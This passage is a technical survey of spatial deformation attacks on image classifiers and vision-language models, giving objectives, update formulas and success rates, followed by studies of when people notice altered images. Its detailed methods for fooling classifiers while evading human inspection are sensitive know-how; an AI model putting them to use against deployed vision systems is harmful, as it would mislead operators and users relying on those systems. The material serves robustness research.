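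where the first index is 0 for left and 1 for right, and the second is 0 for top and 1 for bottom. With a = 0.25 and b = 0.5, the weights are 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125. If the four pixels are 100, 140, 60 and 100, the new value is 90.

This formula varies smoothly with a and b inside each grid square, so the attacker can compute how a slightly longer or shorter displacement changes the classifier's score and improve the flow by gradient methods. An average also stays within the range of the values averaged, so a deformed picture is always a valid image, as Alaifari and colleagues point out. A pixel-level attacker, by contrast, may have to clip values that go past black or white.

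Averaging has a side effect, which is that it softens detail. Shifting the stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) by half a pixel turns every pixel into 0.5, and the pattern disappears. In general, a horizontal shift by a fraction s of a pixel multiplies the contrast of vertical stripes that repeat every P pixels by

$$\sqrt{1 - 2s(1-s)\left(1 - \cos\tfrac{2\pi}{P}\right)}$$

After a half-pixel shift, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep 71% of their contrast, and stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 98%. A whole-pixel shift preserves all the contrast because each new pixel is an exact copy of an old one. A deformation attack therefore adds no grain, but it slightly blurs the places where content has moved by a fraction of a pixel.

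### stAdv: searching for a smooth flow

Xiao and colleagues call their attack stAdv. The attacker starts with a correctly labelled image and a chosen wrong label k, and looks for the flow that minimises

$$L_{adv} + \lambda L_{flow}$$

The first term is the function f from Carlini and Wagner's attack, with κ set to zero and the deformed image as its input. It is positive while any other label scores higher than label k, and zero otherwise.

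The second term keeps the flow smooth. For every pixel p and each of its neighbours q, it adds the length of the difference between their displacements:

$$L_{flow} = \sum_p \sum_{q \in N(p)} \| t(p) - t(q) \|_2$$

The total variation of the flow sums the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels. Two neighbours that move together add nothing to the sum, however far they go. If one moves half a pixel to the left and the other half a pixel to the right, the pair adds one. Because the attack penalises these differences, the optimiser moves whole patches in roughly the same direction.

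Xiao and colleagues say that this term keeps the distance moved small, but it does so only indirectly, since sliding the entire picture five pixels to the left would have a total variation of zero. The term also penalises a sudden jump no more than a gradual stretch. In a single row, the displacements (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) both have a total variation of one. A penalty on squared differences would be three times as large for the jump as for the stretch.

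The weight λ was 0.05 in the main experiments. In a separate set, Xiao and colleagues searched from 0.0005 to 0.05 for the value that fooled the classifier with the least deformation. The attack solves for two numbers per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 picture, compared with the 3,072 colour values that a pixel-level attacker can change. Xiao and colleagues used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the objective curves, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. It shortens a step if the objective has not improved enough. Once the wrong label's score matches the highest of the others, the first term is zero and only the smoothness term remains, so further steps smooth the flow until the label is about to change back.

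In white-box tests on undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers, stAdv succeeded on 99.56% of images against ResNet-32, a small network, and on 98.84% against a network with about a hundred times as many parameters. Against three undefended MNIST classifiers, it succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of digits.

Other groups have repeated the result with their own code or on other models. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021) measured a success rate of 97.3% on CIFAR-10, and 98.8% on a set of ImageNet-like photographs when the attack aimed for a chosen wrong label. In *SSTA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured 100% against five ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers.

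Xiao and colleagues report a root-mean-square displacement of 0.000211 for the ImageNet-like photographs but give no unit, so it is not entirely clear how far the content moves. The figure is probably a fraction of the picture's width, which would make it about 0.06 of a pixel, because a displacement of 0.000211 pixels would change even a black-to-white edge by only a twentieth of a grey level.

### ADef: solving for the flow directly

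Alaifari and colleagues developed a similar attack, ADef, which has no penalty term to balance. Each step treats the classifier as linear and uses a formula to find the smallest flow that should change the label.

Let g be the score of a candidate wrong label minus the score of the correct one, which is negative as long as the classifier is right. By the first-order rule, a displacement t(u) at each position changes g as follows:

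$$g(x^t) \approx g(x) + \sum_u D(u) \cdot t(u), \qquad D(u) = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x(u)} \, \nabla x(u)$$

Here x^t is the deformed image, and D(u) is the product of the classifier's sensitivity and the picture's slope. In a colour image, the attacker adds up this product over the three channels. Infinitely many flows would bring the right-hand side to zero. The one with the smallest sum of squared displacements is the least-squares solution:

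$$t(u) = -\frac{g(x)}{\sum_v |D(v)|^2} \, D(u)$$

For example, suppose the image's slope at three pixels is 30, 0 and 10 grey levels per pixel, and brightening each pixel by one level raises g by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 respectively. The products are 0.6, 0 and 0.3. If g is −0.18, the formula gives displacements of 0.24, 0 and 0.12 pixels, which change the brightness by 7.2, 0 and 1.2 levels. These changes raise g by 0.144, 0 and 0.036, which brings it to zero. The classifier is most sensitive to the second pixel, but the formula doesn't move it because the image is flat there. An FGSM attacker would change the brightness of all three pixels by the same amount.

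The slope affects both the size of the displacement and how much a given displacement changes the brightness. The change in brightness is therefore proportional to the square of the slope, so an edge twice as steep changes four times as much. This makes the brightness changes even more concentrated on outlines than the flow is.

The raw solution can be jagged, since the classifier's gradient varies a lot from pixel to pixel. Alaifari and colleagues smooth it with a Gaussian blur S, which replaces each displacement by a weighted average of those around it. Blurring the finished flow would weaken it by an unknown amount, so they blur D first, call the result α, and use

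$$t = -\frac{g(x)}{\sum_v |\alpha(v)|^2} \, S\alpha$$

Because a Gaussian blur is symmetric, it can be moved from one factor of each product to the other without changing the sum, so the sum of D · Sα equals the sum of |α|². The smoothed flow therefore still closes the gap exactly in the linear approximation.

The real classifier is not linear, so the attacker deforms the image, checks the label, and repeats the calculation on the deformed image if the label is still correct. If the process stalls on the border between two labels, the attacker lengthens the total flow by 10% on ImageNet or 20% on MNIST. When there are several candidate labels, each step uses the one that needs the smallest maximum displacement. Each repeated deformation interpolates the image again, which softens it further. The attacker can avoid this by adding up the flows and applying the total once to the original image.

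Alaifari and colleagues tested ADef on ImageNet, aiming for the second most likely label and counting an attack as successful only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. Against Inception v3, ADef succeeded on 98.94% of correctly classified photographs, after about four steps on average. The largest displacement in each picture averaged 0.60 pixels, and the largest change in brightness averaged 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 52 grey levels. Such a short movement can change brightness that much only if the picture contains edges with a slope of roughly 87 grey levels per pixel or more.

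Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception v3 experiment with wider blurs:

| Standard deviation of the blur, in pixels | Success rate | Average largest displacement, in pixels | Average largest brightness change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.12% | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 | 0.37 |

A wide blur averages together displacements that would otherwise point in opposite directions, and it spreads them into flat areas where movement has no effect. To compensate, the attacker has to move everything further. Part of the drop in success comes from the 3-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider rather strict for very smooth flows, since a large region can shift by several pixels without looking different.

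On MNIST, ADef succeeded on more than 99.5% of digits, but the largest displacement in each image averaged more than a pixel, and the images are only 28 pixels wide. Alaifari and colleagues write that in some cases the digit took on features of the one it was misclassified as. For example, the top of one 4 curved so that the digit looked more like a 9. If the deformation goes far enough, a person may also be unsure which digit it is, and the image is then no longer an adversarial example.

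### Sliding and rotating the whole picture

Engstrom and colleagues gave the attacker only three numbers, a rotation angle θ and two shifts. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}$$

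One attack rotates the picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to about a tenth of its width in each direction. Anyone would notice a 30-degree tilt, but the images look like carelessly taken photographs rather than tampered ones.

With so few numbers, the attacker can simply try them all. Engstrom and colleagues tested a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations per image. They compared this with picking the worst of ten random combinations, and with 200 steps of gradient ascent on the three numbers. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary models:

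| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On the two collections of photographs, gradient ascent did no better than a single random guess. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite for pixel-level attacks, where gradients reliably lead to high loss from any starting point. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, where gradient ascent gets stuck. The angles that fool a classifier fall in scattered ranges, so 12 degrees may work while 11 and 14 do not.

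The grid and the random guesses need only the model's outputs, so an attacker without access to its gradients can use them. Ten guesses per image were enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20%.

Rotating a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, but this missing content does not fully explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the pictures with a black border wide enough to hold everything and trained models on them. The full grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

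Interpolation may also cause errors, since every rotation blurs the image slightly. *Alias-Free ViT* shows that movement alone can reduce accuracy. In one of its tests, the attacker shifts the image by whole pixels and wraps those that leave one side around to the other, so no pixel values are blended or lost. The worst such shift reduced the ImageNet accuracy of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, from 82.0% to 70.9%.

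The errors arise because networks shrink the picture as they process it. When a network keeps only every second value of a fine pattern, moving the pattern by one pixel can change the result, which is called aliasing. The paper's own model filters out detail that is too fine to survive each shrinking step and uses a form of attention that treats content the same way when it shifts. Under the same attack, its accuracy was 81.3%, half a percentage point below normal.

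Engstrom and colleagues found that training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures also helps, raising accuracy against the full grid to 59% on CIFAR-10 but only to 33% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random combinations, then taking the model's most common answer across several randomly moved copies of each input, raised accuracy to 82% and 56%. Adversarial training against pixel noise gave little protection. It left 6% accuracy against the grid on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy from 26% to 1% on MNIST. When the researchers combined rotations with pixel noise, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

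### Flows limited to colour or to one object

Aydin and colleagues move only the colour. They convert the picture to YUV, where the Y channel holds the brightness and the U and V channels hold the colour. The attacker finds a flow for U and V, leaves Y untouched and recombines the channels. Outlines and shading stay in place, while colours spill slightly across them. People see fine detail mostly through brightness, which is why image and video compression keeps less detail in the colour channels. The attack has no smoothness penalty, because a jagged flow in the colour channels does not bend outlines.

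This attack fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on 98.1% of pictures. When it had to produce a specific wrong label, it succeeded on 96.1% of the ImageNet-like photographs. Another version uses the tanh function to keep each displacement below one pixel horizontally and vertically. Its success rates on the same two tests were 88.8% and 86.8%.

These rates apply only to colourful pictures. Aydin and colleagues left out 1,467 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 97 of the 1,000 photographs because they had too little colour. By the first-order rule, moving the U and V channels of a nearly grey picture changes almost nothing, because those channels are almost flat. Since the attack leaves Y unaltered, the operator can undo it by converting every picture to grey. But Aydin and colleagues found that this conversion reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6%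 to 79.5% on the photographs.

Liu and colleagues restrict the flow to the main object instead. A separate program, TRACER, marks the part of the picture most likely to catch the eye, and the attacker deforms only that part:

$$y = M \odot x^t + (1 - M) \odot x$$

The mask M is 1 inside the marked area and 0 outside. It first covers only the pixels where TRACER's confidence is highest. If the attack has not succeeded after a set number of steps, the mask grows and the limit on the size of the flow may change. This adjustable limit replaces stAdv's total-variation penalty. Against the five ImageNet classifiers, the attack succeeded on 99.86% to 100% of images.

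Leaving the background alone loses little, which fits with stAdv's flow being concentrated on the bike. The gain is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues report an average LPIPS distance from the original of 0.0038 for their images and 0.1595 for stAdv's. Aydin and colleagues, apparently using the same set of photographs, measured only 0.021 for stAdv, even though they were forcing a chosen label, which is normally harder. The stAdv images in Liu and colleagues' comparison were therefore probably far more deformed than they had to be.

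### One flow for every picture

All the attacks so far compute a new deformation for each image. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, looked for a single flow that fools a classifier on most images. Their method, GUAP, trains a small neural network that takes random numbers as input and produces a flow, a noise pattern or both. Training adjusts the network so that applying its output to thousands of different pictures changes as many labels as possible. The attacker can then apply the same flow to any new picture without computing another one.

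A universal flow is fixed in advance, so it cannot adapt to the outlines in each picture. But by the first-order rule, it changes pixel values only where the picture has a slope, so the same flow changes each picture differently, along that picture's edges. The difference images in the GUAP paper show this. A universal noise pattern instead adds the same change to every picture, including in flat areas.

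The budget limits the root-mean-square difference between the displacements of adjacent pixels, taken over the whole picture. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues later treat it as a limit on each pair of neighbours, but a few pairs can differ by much more if most differ by less. They set the budget to 0.1 after inspecting examples. Straight lines bent visibly above that value, although in pictures of natural objects the distortion was still hard to see at larger values.

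GUAP's best results combine a flow with noise. With noise of up to 0.04, or about 10 grey levels, and a flow within the budget, it fooled VGG19 on 99.24% of ImageNet pictures and GoogLeNet on 97.82%. The noise alone fooled them on 94.80% and 90.60%. With the noise reduced to 0.03, adding the flow gave a rate of 94.42% for GoogLeNet, still higher than the stronger noise alone. The flow therefore makes the combined attack more effective, but these figures do not show that a universal flow is a strong attack by itself.

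### Deformations of 2025 and 2026

Newer research has turned to models that answer questions about pictures or describe them. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels or rotated them by 30 degrees in either direction, without any optimisation, and checked whether the answer to a question changed. At least one of the shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images, and at least one of the two rotations changed it on 15%. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 17% and 16%.

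Newer models have replaced both. The figures also overstate the number of errors, because some answers may have changed from wrong to right, and a rotation can change the correct answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Only about 7–8% of single shifts changed the answer, but an attacker can try several, as Engstrom and colleagues did with classifiers.

*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attacks such models with an optimised deformation that imitates wrinkles in paper or cloth. The attacker gives every point of the picture an imaginary height by adding ripples of three sizes around randomly placed centres. Each point moves in proportion to the slope of this imaginary surface, so content stretches or bunches up on the sides of a wrinkle and stays put on its crest. The attacker then lightens or darkens the picture according to the height, to imitate light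 on a creased sheet.

Only a few numbers control the wrinkles, so the attacker needs no gradients. Hu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of eight candidate settings, recombines and mutates them, and repeats this for up to 350 trials per image. Until the predicted label changes, settings score higher for lowering the probability of the correct label and for keeping the image similar to the original. After that, only similarity counts toward the score.

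Hu and colleagues attacked four versions of CLIP, a type of model that labels a picture by comparing it with written category names. On 300 photographs, accuracy fell from between 93% and 98% to between 42% and 66%. They then gave the same altered pictures to other models. The share of questions LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly fell from 68% to 45%, although the attack had not been optimised against it.

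Hu and colleagues describe the change in brightness as mild, but their settings allow much larger changes. At the darkest permitted setting, the attack multiplies every pixel by a number between 0.4 and 0.6. The losses in accuracy therefore cannot be attributed to displacement alone, and the attack is better described as mixed.

A purer deformation comes from radar imaging. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, place nine control points on a radar picture of a vehicle in a grid of three by three and let the attacker move them. A thin-plate spline, a formula based on how a thin metal sheet bends, fills in the movement between them. Each coordinate of the sampling position is a linear function of u and v plus a weighted sum of terms of the form

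$$U(r) = r^2 \ln r$$

where r is the distance to a control point. The attacker follows the gradient with respect to the 18 coordinates, averages it over several warped copies to reduce noise, and keeps the central point, where the vehicle is, within a tighter limit than the eight around it. The idea is that these classifiers rely heavily on the background, where people are less likely to notice a distortion.

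With full access to the model, the attack succeeded 78.62% of the time, averaged over eight classifiers. That is well below the rates of stAdv and ADef, as one might expect of an attack with 18 unknowns in total instead of two per pixel. It was still the highest rate in the comparison. PGD reached only 72.95%, which is low for a white-box pixel-level attack on undefended models.

*AutoFFS* (2026) uses adversarial deformation to plan facial feminisation surgery rather than to deceive. It deforms medical scans until a group of classifiers assigns them to a chosen class. The change of shape has to be real, so smoothness matters even more here. One of the method's two penalties is the bending energy, the average squared second derivative of the displacement. Shifting, rotating or evenly stretching the scan adds nothing to this penalty, but a sudden jump in the displacement, which total variation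 penalises less, increases it greatly.

### Warping used only to compute noise

Several methods with similar names are not deformation attacks at all. In a surrogate attack, noise fitted too closely to the surrogate tends to fail on other models. To avoid this, the attacker warps the picture in several ways during the computation and looks for noise that works on all the warped copies. In its simplest form, a step is

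$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_k \nabla_r J(T_k(x + r), \ell)\right)$$

where each T_k is a different warp, J is the surrogate's loss and ℓ the correct label. The warps appear only inside the gradient. At the end, the attacker adds r to the original, unwarped picture.

*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) lists resizing, translation and scaling among the operations that transformation-based attacks use. It also reports that these attacks sometimes give worse results than attacks without warping when the target model labels every pixel separately.

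Zhang, Qin and colleagues contrast their attack with an earlier one, DeCoWa, which also bends the image with thin-plate splines, but only to compute better noise.

Warps with more adjustable parameters do not necessarily work better for this purpose. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) compared several warps on noise computed with a ResNet-50 surrogate. Perspective changes, which have eight parameters and keep straight lines straight, gave an average success rate of 80.7%. Thin-plate splines with 18 parameters stayed below 75%, and elastic deformations, which displace each pixel separately, stayed below 70%. The paper attributes the splines' result to bent lines and distorted objects, which make the surrogate's gradients unreliable. Whichever warp the attacker uses, the final image contains pixel-level noise and its content has not moved.

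## What people notice

Perceptibility is how often people notice that someone has altered an image. It depends on the viewing conditions and the kind of change, because people notice some changes much sooner than others of the same size.

### Why grain shows in a sky and hides in grass

Vision scientists measure how well people see fine detail by showing them stripes and lowering the contrast until the stripes disappear. They express the width of the stripes in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the visual field. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees. People see stripes of medium width best. Among 29 participants in *Beauty and the beholder*, sensitivity to contrast peaked at 4 cycles per degree.

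The visibility of grain therefore depends on how large the picture appears. In *Detection of chromatic and luminance distortions in natural scenes*, Jennings, Wang and colleagues used a screen with about 64 pixels per degree at a distance of one metre. The finest possible grain, which alternates at every pixel, has 32 cycles per degree on that screen, far above the peak. If the viewer enlarges the picture eight times, perhaps to inspect a 32-pixel thumbnail, the same grain has 4 cycles per degree, where people see best. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial noise on a normally trained model covers all frequencies evenly, so some of its components are likely to be near the peak at any normal size.

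The background matters as well. A pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, an effect called masking. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, people needed more contrast to detect a target when the surrounding pattern had a contrast of 40% than when it had 15%. Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023), in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*, summarise earlier measurements on natural backgrounds in a simple rule:

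$$\text{threshold} \propto L \times C \times S$$

The threshold is the weakest target that people can detect, L is the brightness of the background, C is its contrast, and S is its similarity to the target. Suppose a patch of grass and a patch of sky are equally bright, but the grass has five times the contrast. By this rule, the grass can hide at least five times as much grain, and probably more, because grass is fine and irregular like the grain. The rule must fail for a perfectly flat background, because it implies that people could see even the faintest grain there.

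FGSM changes the sky by the same amount as the grass, so viewers are most likely to notice the attack in the sky, where there is little texture to mask it. The smoothed attacks of Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues benefit from masking because they allow rough noise only where the picture itself is rough.

### No Lp norm predicts when people notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any Lp norm matches what people see. Participants started with an unaltered photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step. They stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different, and could go back to check. The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph, including FGSM and PGD noise. They enrolled 68 people and kept the 42 who passed four attention checks.

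Participants noticed different kinds of change at different L2 norms, so the norm did not match perception. On the macaw picture, the median participant noticed PGD noise at a norm of 1,049, but noticed a change that moved every value evenly towards mid-grey only at 4,402. Spread over the picture's 268,203 values, that is about 2 brightness levels for the noise and 8.5 for the even change, so people were about four times as sensitive to the noise in this comparison.

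Another comparison rules out every Lp norm at once. When s values each change by the same amount a, the norm is

$$\|r\|_p = a\, s^{1/p}$$

If an Lp norm predicted visibility, two changes that alter the same number of values would become visible at the same amount of change per value, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat picture, either scattered at random or around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes when each value had shifted by 62 levels, and those around the eyes at 37. L0 also fails because it counts the changed pixels but ignores how much each one changes.

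A change was sometimes harder to see when it covered a larger area. People noticed a change to a central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 levels, but noticed the same change to the whole picture only at a median of 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

The L3 norm came closest to matching people's judgements of the measures tested, but it still varied considerably between kinds of change. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants watched each change grow from the original, whereas a guard would see only a single picture. Participants also knew that only pixel values would change, with no rotation or movement, so the results do not apply to deformations.

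### How much noise people report

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people about altered photographs of birds. Each person first saw an unaltered picture beside one altered with a budget of 8/255, then another pair with a budget of 1/255. Each person then judged ten photographs in five versions each, one unaltered and four attacked with the usual budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

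People did poorly at 1/255 and 2/255, but they recognised most altered pictures at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. The threshold appears similar in Sen and colleagues' data, where the median participant noticed FGSM noise on the panda when it changed each value by about 4 levels on average.

Redgrave and Czajka conclude that faint attacks are more dangerous because an operator could spot stronger ones. Their accuracy figures support this for undefended models. At a strength of 1/255, a set of standard attacks reduced the accuracy of their two ordinary bird classifiers to 0.15% and 0.05%, so an attacker didn't need visible noise.

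The rates probably overstate how well people notice the noise. Participants knew what to look for, had seen examples, and saw every bird five times, so they could compare a noisy version with a clean one from memory.

A more recent test gave much lower detection rates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduces M-Attack-V2, a pixel-level attack on models that process both pictures and text. Participants saw 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each as perturbed or clean. They caught 42% of the attacked pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. The 8/255 rate is about a third of Redgrave and Czajka's at the same budget, but the two tests used different pictures, instructions and noise.

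A second test in the same paper suggests that noise patterns with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in visibility. Ten people each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. The researchers told them that exactly half were perturbed and asked them to pick those 20. People picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, and about 30% from M-Attack and M-Attack-V2. Since everyone had to pick half the pictures, these figures only rank the attacks and don't show how often people would have noticed each one without being told how many to pick.

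### Why small, smooth displacements are hard to see

Jennings and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Kingdom, Field and Olmos compared shifts with added noise at equal L2 distance from the original image. Viewers were more sensitive to the noise. People constantly see objects shift and change shape as they move their heads, but they rarely see grain spread over a scene. Kingdom and colleagues suggested that the visual system discards information about familiar changes so that it can recognise the same scene from different positions.

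This is good evidence that L2 distance exaggerates how visible movement is. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because even a tiny shift produces a large L2 distance. An attacker needs to know which change is less visible when both fool the classifier, and Kingdom and colleagues did not use a classifier.

Jennings and colleagues measured how far the content of an image can move before people notice. They distorted photographs with waves that displaced the content back and forth, horizontally and vertically. Five people saw a distorted and an undistorted picture one after the other, for a fifth of a second each, and chose the distorted one. The researchers varied the wave's strength and frequency, then found the strength at which people were right about 82% of the time.

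The more gradual the wave, the further content could move unnoticed. Doubling the length of the wave roughly doubled the displacement that people overlooked. If the displacement is

$$t(u) = A \sin(2\pi f u)$$

then its steepest rate of change is 2πfA. The threshold for A was roughly proportional to 1/f, so people noticed the distortion at about the same rate of change each time. For example, a wave that repeats every 400 pixels can move content ten times as far as one that repeats every 40 pixels before people see it.

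This supports Xiao and colleagues' decision to penalise differences between neighbouring displacements. Their total-variation penalty is imperfect, however, because it treats a sudden jump the same as a gradual stretch, and Jennings and colleagues' result implies that people would notice the jump first.

Jennings and colleagues found that people miss displacements only partly because they don't have the original to compare with, which is a common explanation. In half of their conditions, the undistorted picture showed the same scene as the distorted one, and in the other half it showed a different scene. Whether the scenes matched made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that people rely on an internal sense of how a normal scene looks, so they miss a small distortion if the result still looks normal.

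Having the original for comparison matters more with a uniform shift, which stretches nothing and leaves a normal-looking picture. A viewer who can flip between the two versions in the same place may see the content jump, but only if their attention is in the right place. *Change Detection* (Rensink, 2002) reviews experiments in which people often missed large changes in plain view, and argues that seeing a change requires focused attention.

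Movement of colour alone is even harder to see. Jennings and colleagues separated brightness from colour, as Aydin and colleagues do in their attack, and distorted one at a time. People were generally less sensitive to distorted colour, especially when the displacement varied quickly from place to place. When it varied slowly, they noticed displaced colour about as easily as displaced brightness, provided the brightness pattern was intact. Even visible colour distortions did little to make the scene itself look distorted. Only two or three people took part in these experiments, but the results suggest that Aydin and colleagues lose little by leaving out a smoothness penalty.

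People attacking digital watermarks relied on the same weakness before adversarial images existed. A watermark is a faint signal hidden in a picture, for example to identify its owner, and a detection program may look for it at exact positions. The information hiding homepage's *Stirmark Benchmark 4.0* describes StirMark, a tool first released in November 1997 that applied small random geometric distortions so that detection programs could no longer find the watermark.

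Researchers therefore needed to know how much distortion viewers would accept. *Geometric Distortion in Image and Video Watermarking* (2004) proposed a way to measure the loss of quality. Menegaz (2007), in *Perceptual quality evaluation of geometric distortions in images*, noted that perception research had neglected geometric distortions, and tested how the settings of a mathematical distortion model affected visibility. D'Angelo (2009), in *Characterization and quality evaluation of geometric distortions in images*, set out to define the class of distortions viewers would tolerate.

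### Where a warp shows

Jennings and colleagues also describe an experiment from Bex's *(In) Sensitivity to spatial distortion in natural scenes* (2010), in which people were most sensitive to distortions in regions with edges. This makes the attack harder to hide, because only displacements at edges affect the classifier.

Deformations are especially easy to notice in straight lines because viewers know how the lines should look. A shift, rotation or change of perspective keeps them straight, but a flow that varies from pixel to pixel will usually bend them. A slight bend looks wrong in a door frame but normal in a branch. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues saw this difference with their universal flows.

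A small uneven displacement can also make a line of printed text look wavy, because letters have familiar shapes and thin, high-contrast strokes. Deforming a face is risky too, because people know facial proportions well and look at the eyes. This fits the cat experiment by Sen and colleagues, in which changes around the eyes were noticeable much sooner, although those changes were to brightness, not position.

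A forest or a gravel path has few distinct shapes that would reveal a small displacement. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* replaced small patches of photographs with artificial texture and found that people detected the change more easily where the picture showed distinct structure than where it showed texture. Replacing a patch is a more drastic change than a small displacement, but displacements are probably also easier to notice in structured areas.

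Displacement is harder to hide in tiny images. Xiao and colleagues report a root-mean-square displacement about 245 times as large for MNIST digits as for their ImageNet-like photographs. If the unit is a fraction of the picture's width, as seems likely, the displacement for the digits is about 1.5 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide. A person can see a movement of that size in a thin pen stroke. Xiao and colleagues argue that people barely notice it because handwriting varies in the same way. That is plausible, but they tested human viewers only on the photographs.

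### The stAdv user study

Xiao and colleagues altered 600 photographs with stAdv. They showed each one beside its original for two seconds, then gave people unlimited time to choose the more realistic of the two. They collected 2,740 judgements from 93 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with no more than 50 from any one person. People chose the altered picture in 47.01% of trials, plus or minus 1.96 percentage points. People who couldn't tell the difference would have chosen it about 50% of the time.

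Xiao and colleagues call the pictures almost indistinguishable from natural images, which is fair for this test. They don't say what the margin means, but it is close to the usual 95% margin for that many judgements. If so, 50% lies just outside it, and people did slightly better than chance. If people recognise the altered picture in a share d of trials and guess in the rest, they choose it as more realistic in a share

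$$\frac{1-d}{2}$$

of all trials. A result of 47.01% gives a d of about 6%.

People may have noticed more than the test measured, because they had to choose which picture looked more realistic. A person could see that a bicycle wheel had a different outline in the two pictures without knowing which one was real. Asking whether the pictures were identical might have given a higher detection rate. The two-second limit also made detection harder. On the other hand, most viewers outside a laboratory would never see the original to compare.

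The study also included no pixel-level attack, so it cannot show that warps are less noticeable than noise. The paper compares stAdv with FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack only through example pictures, with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The noise is easy to see in many such pictures, but those budgets are far larger than needed to fool an undefended model. Noise as faint as Carlini and Wagner's on ImageNet might also have scored close to 50%. A fair comparison has to show viewers both kinds of attack under the same procedure, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in 2021.

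### Colour changes and diffusion models

Researchers often assume that an attack without visible grain looks natural. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on six attacks that don't limit how much each pixel can change. Three recolour the picture, and the other three redraw it with diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

The researchers collected complete results from 346 people who had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers chose the pictures at random, so people did not normally see an altered picture next to its original.

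To count as imperceptible, an attack had to pass an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference, and a small study can easily fail to find one that exists. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so that the researchers have to show that the difference is smaller than a set margin, here 0.2 points. All six attacks failed:

| Attack | Method | Success rate | Real pictures | Altered pictures | Gap |
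|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | colour | 14% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | colour | 31% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 92% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | diffusion | 43% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. AdvPP and ACA also lowered the ratings of the real pictures, which suggests people became less sure of themselves, so Fazlija and colleagues look at the gap as well as the rating of the altered pictures.

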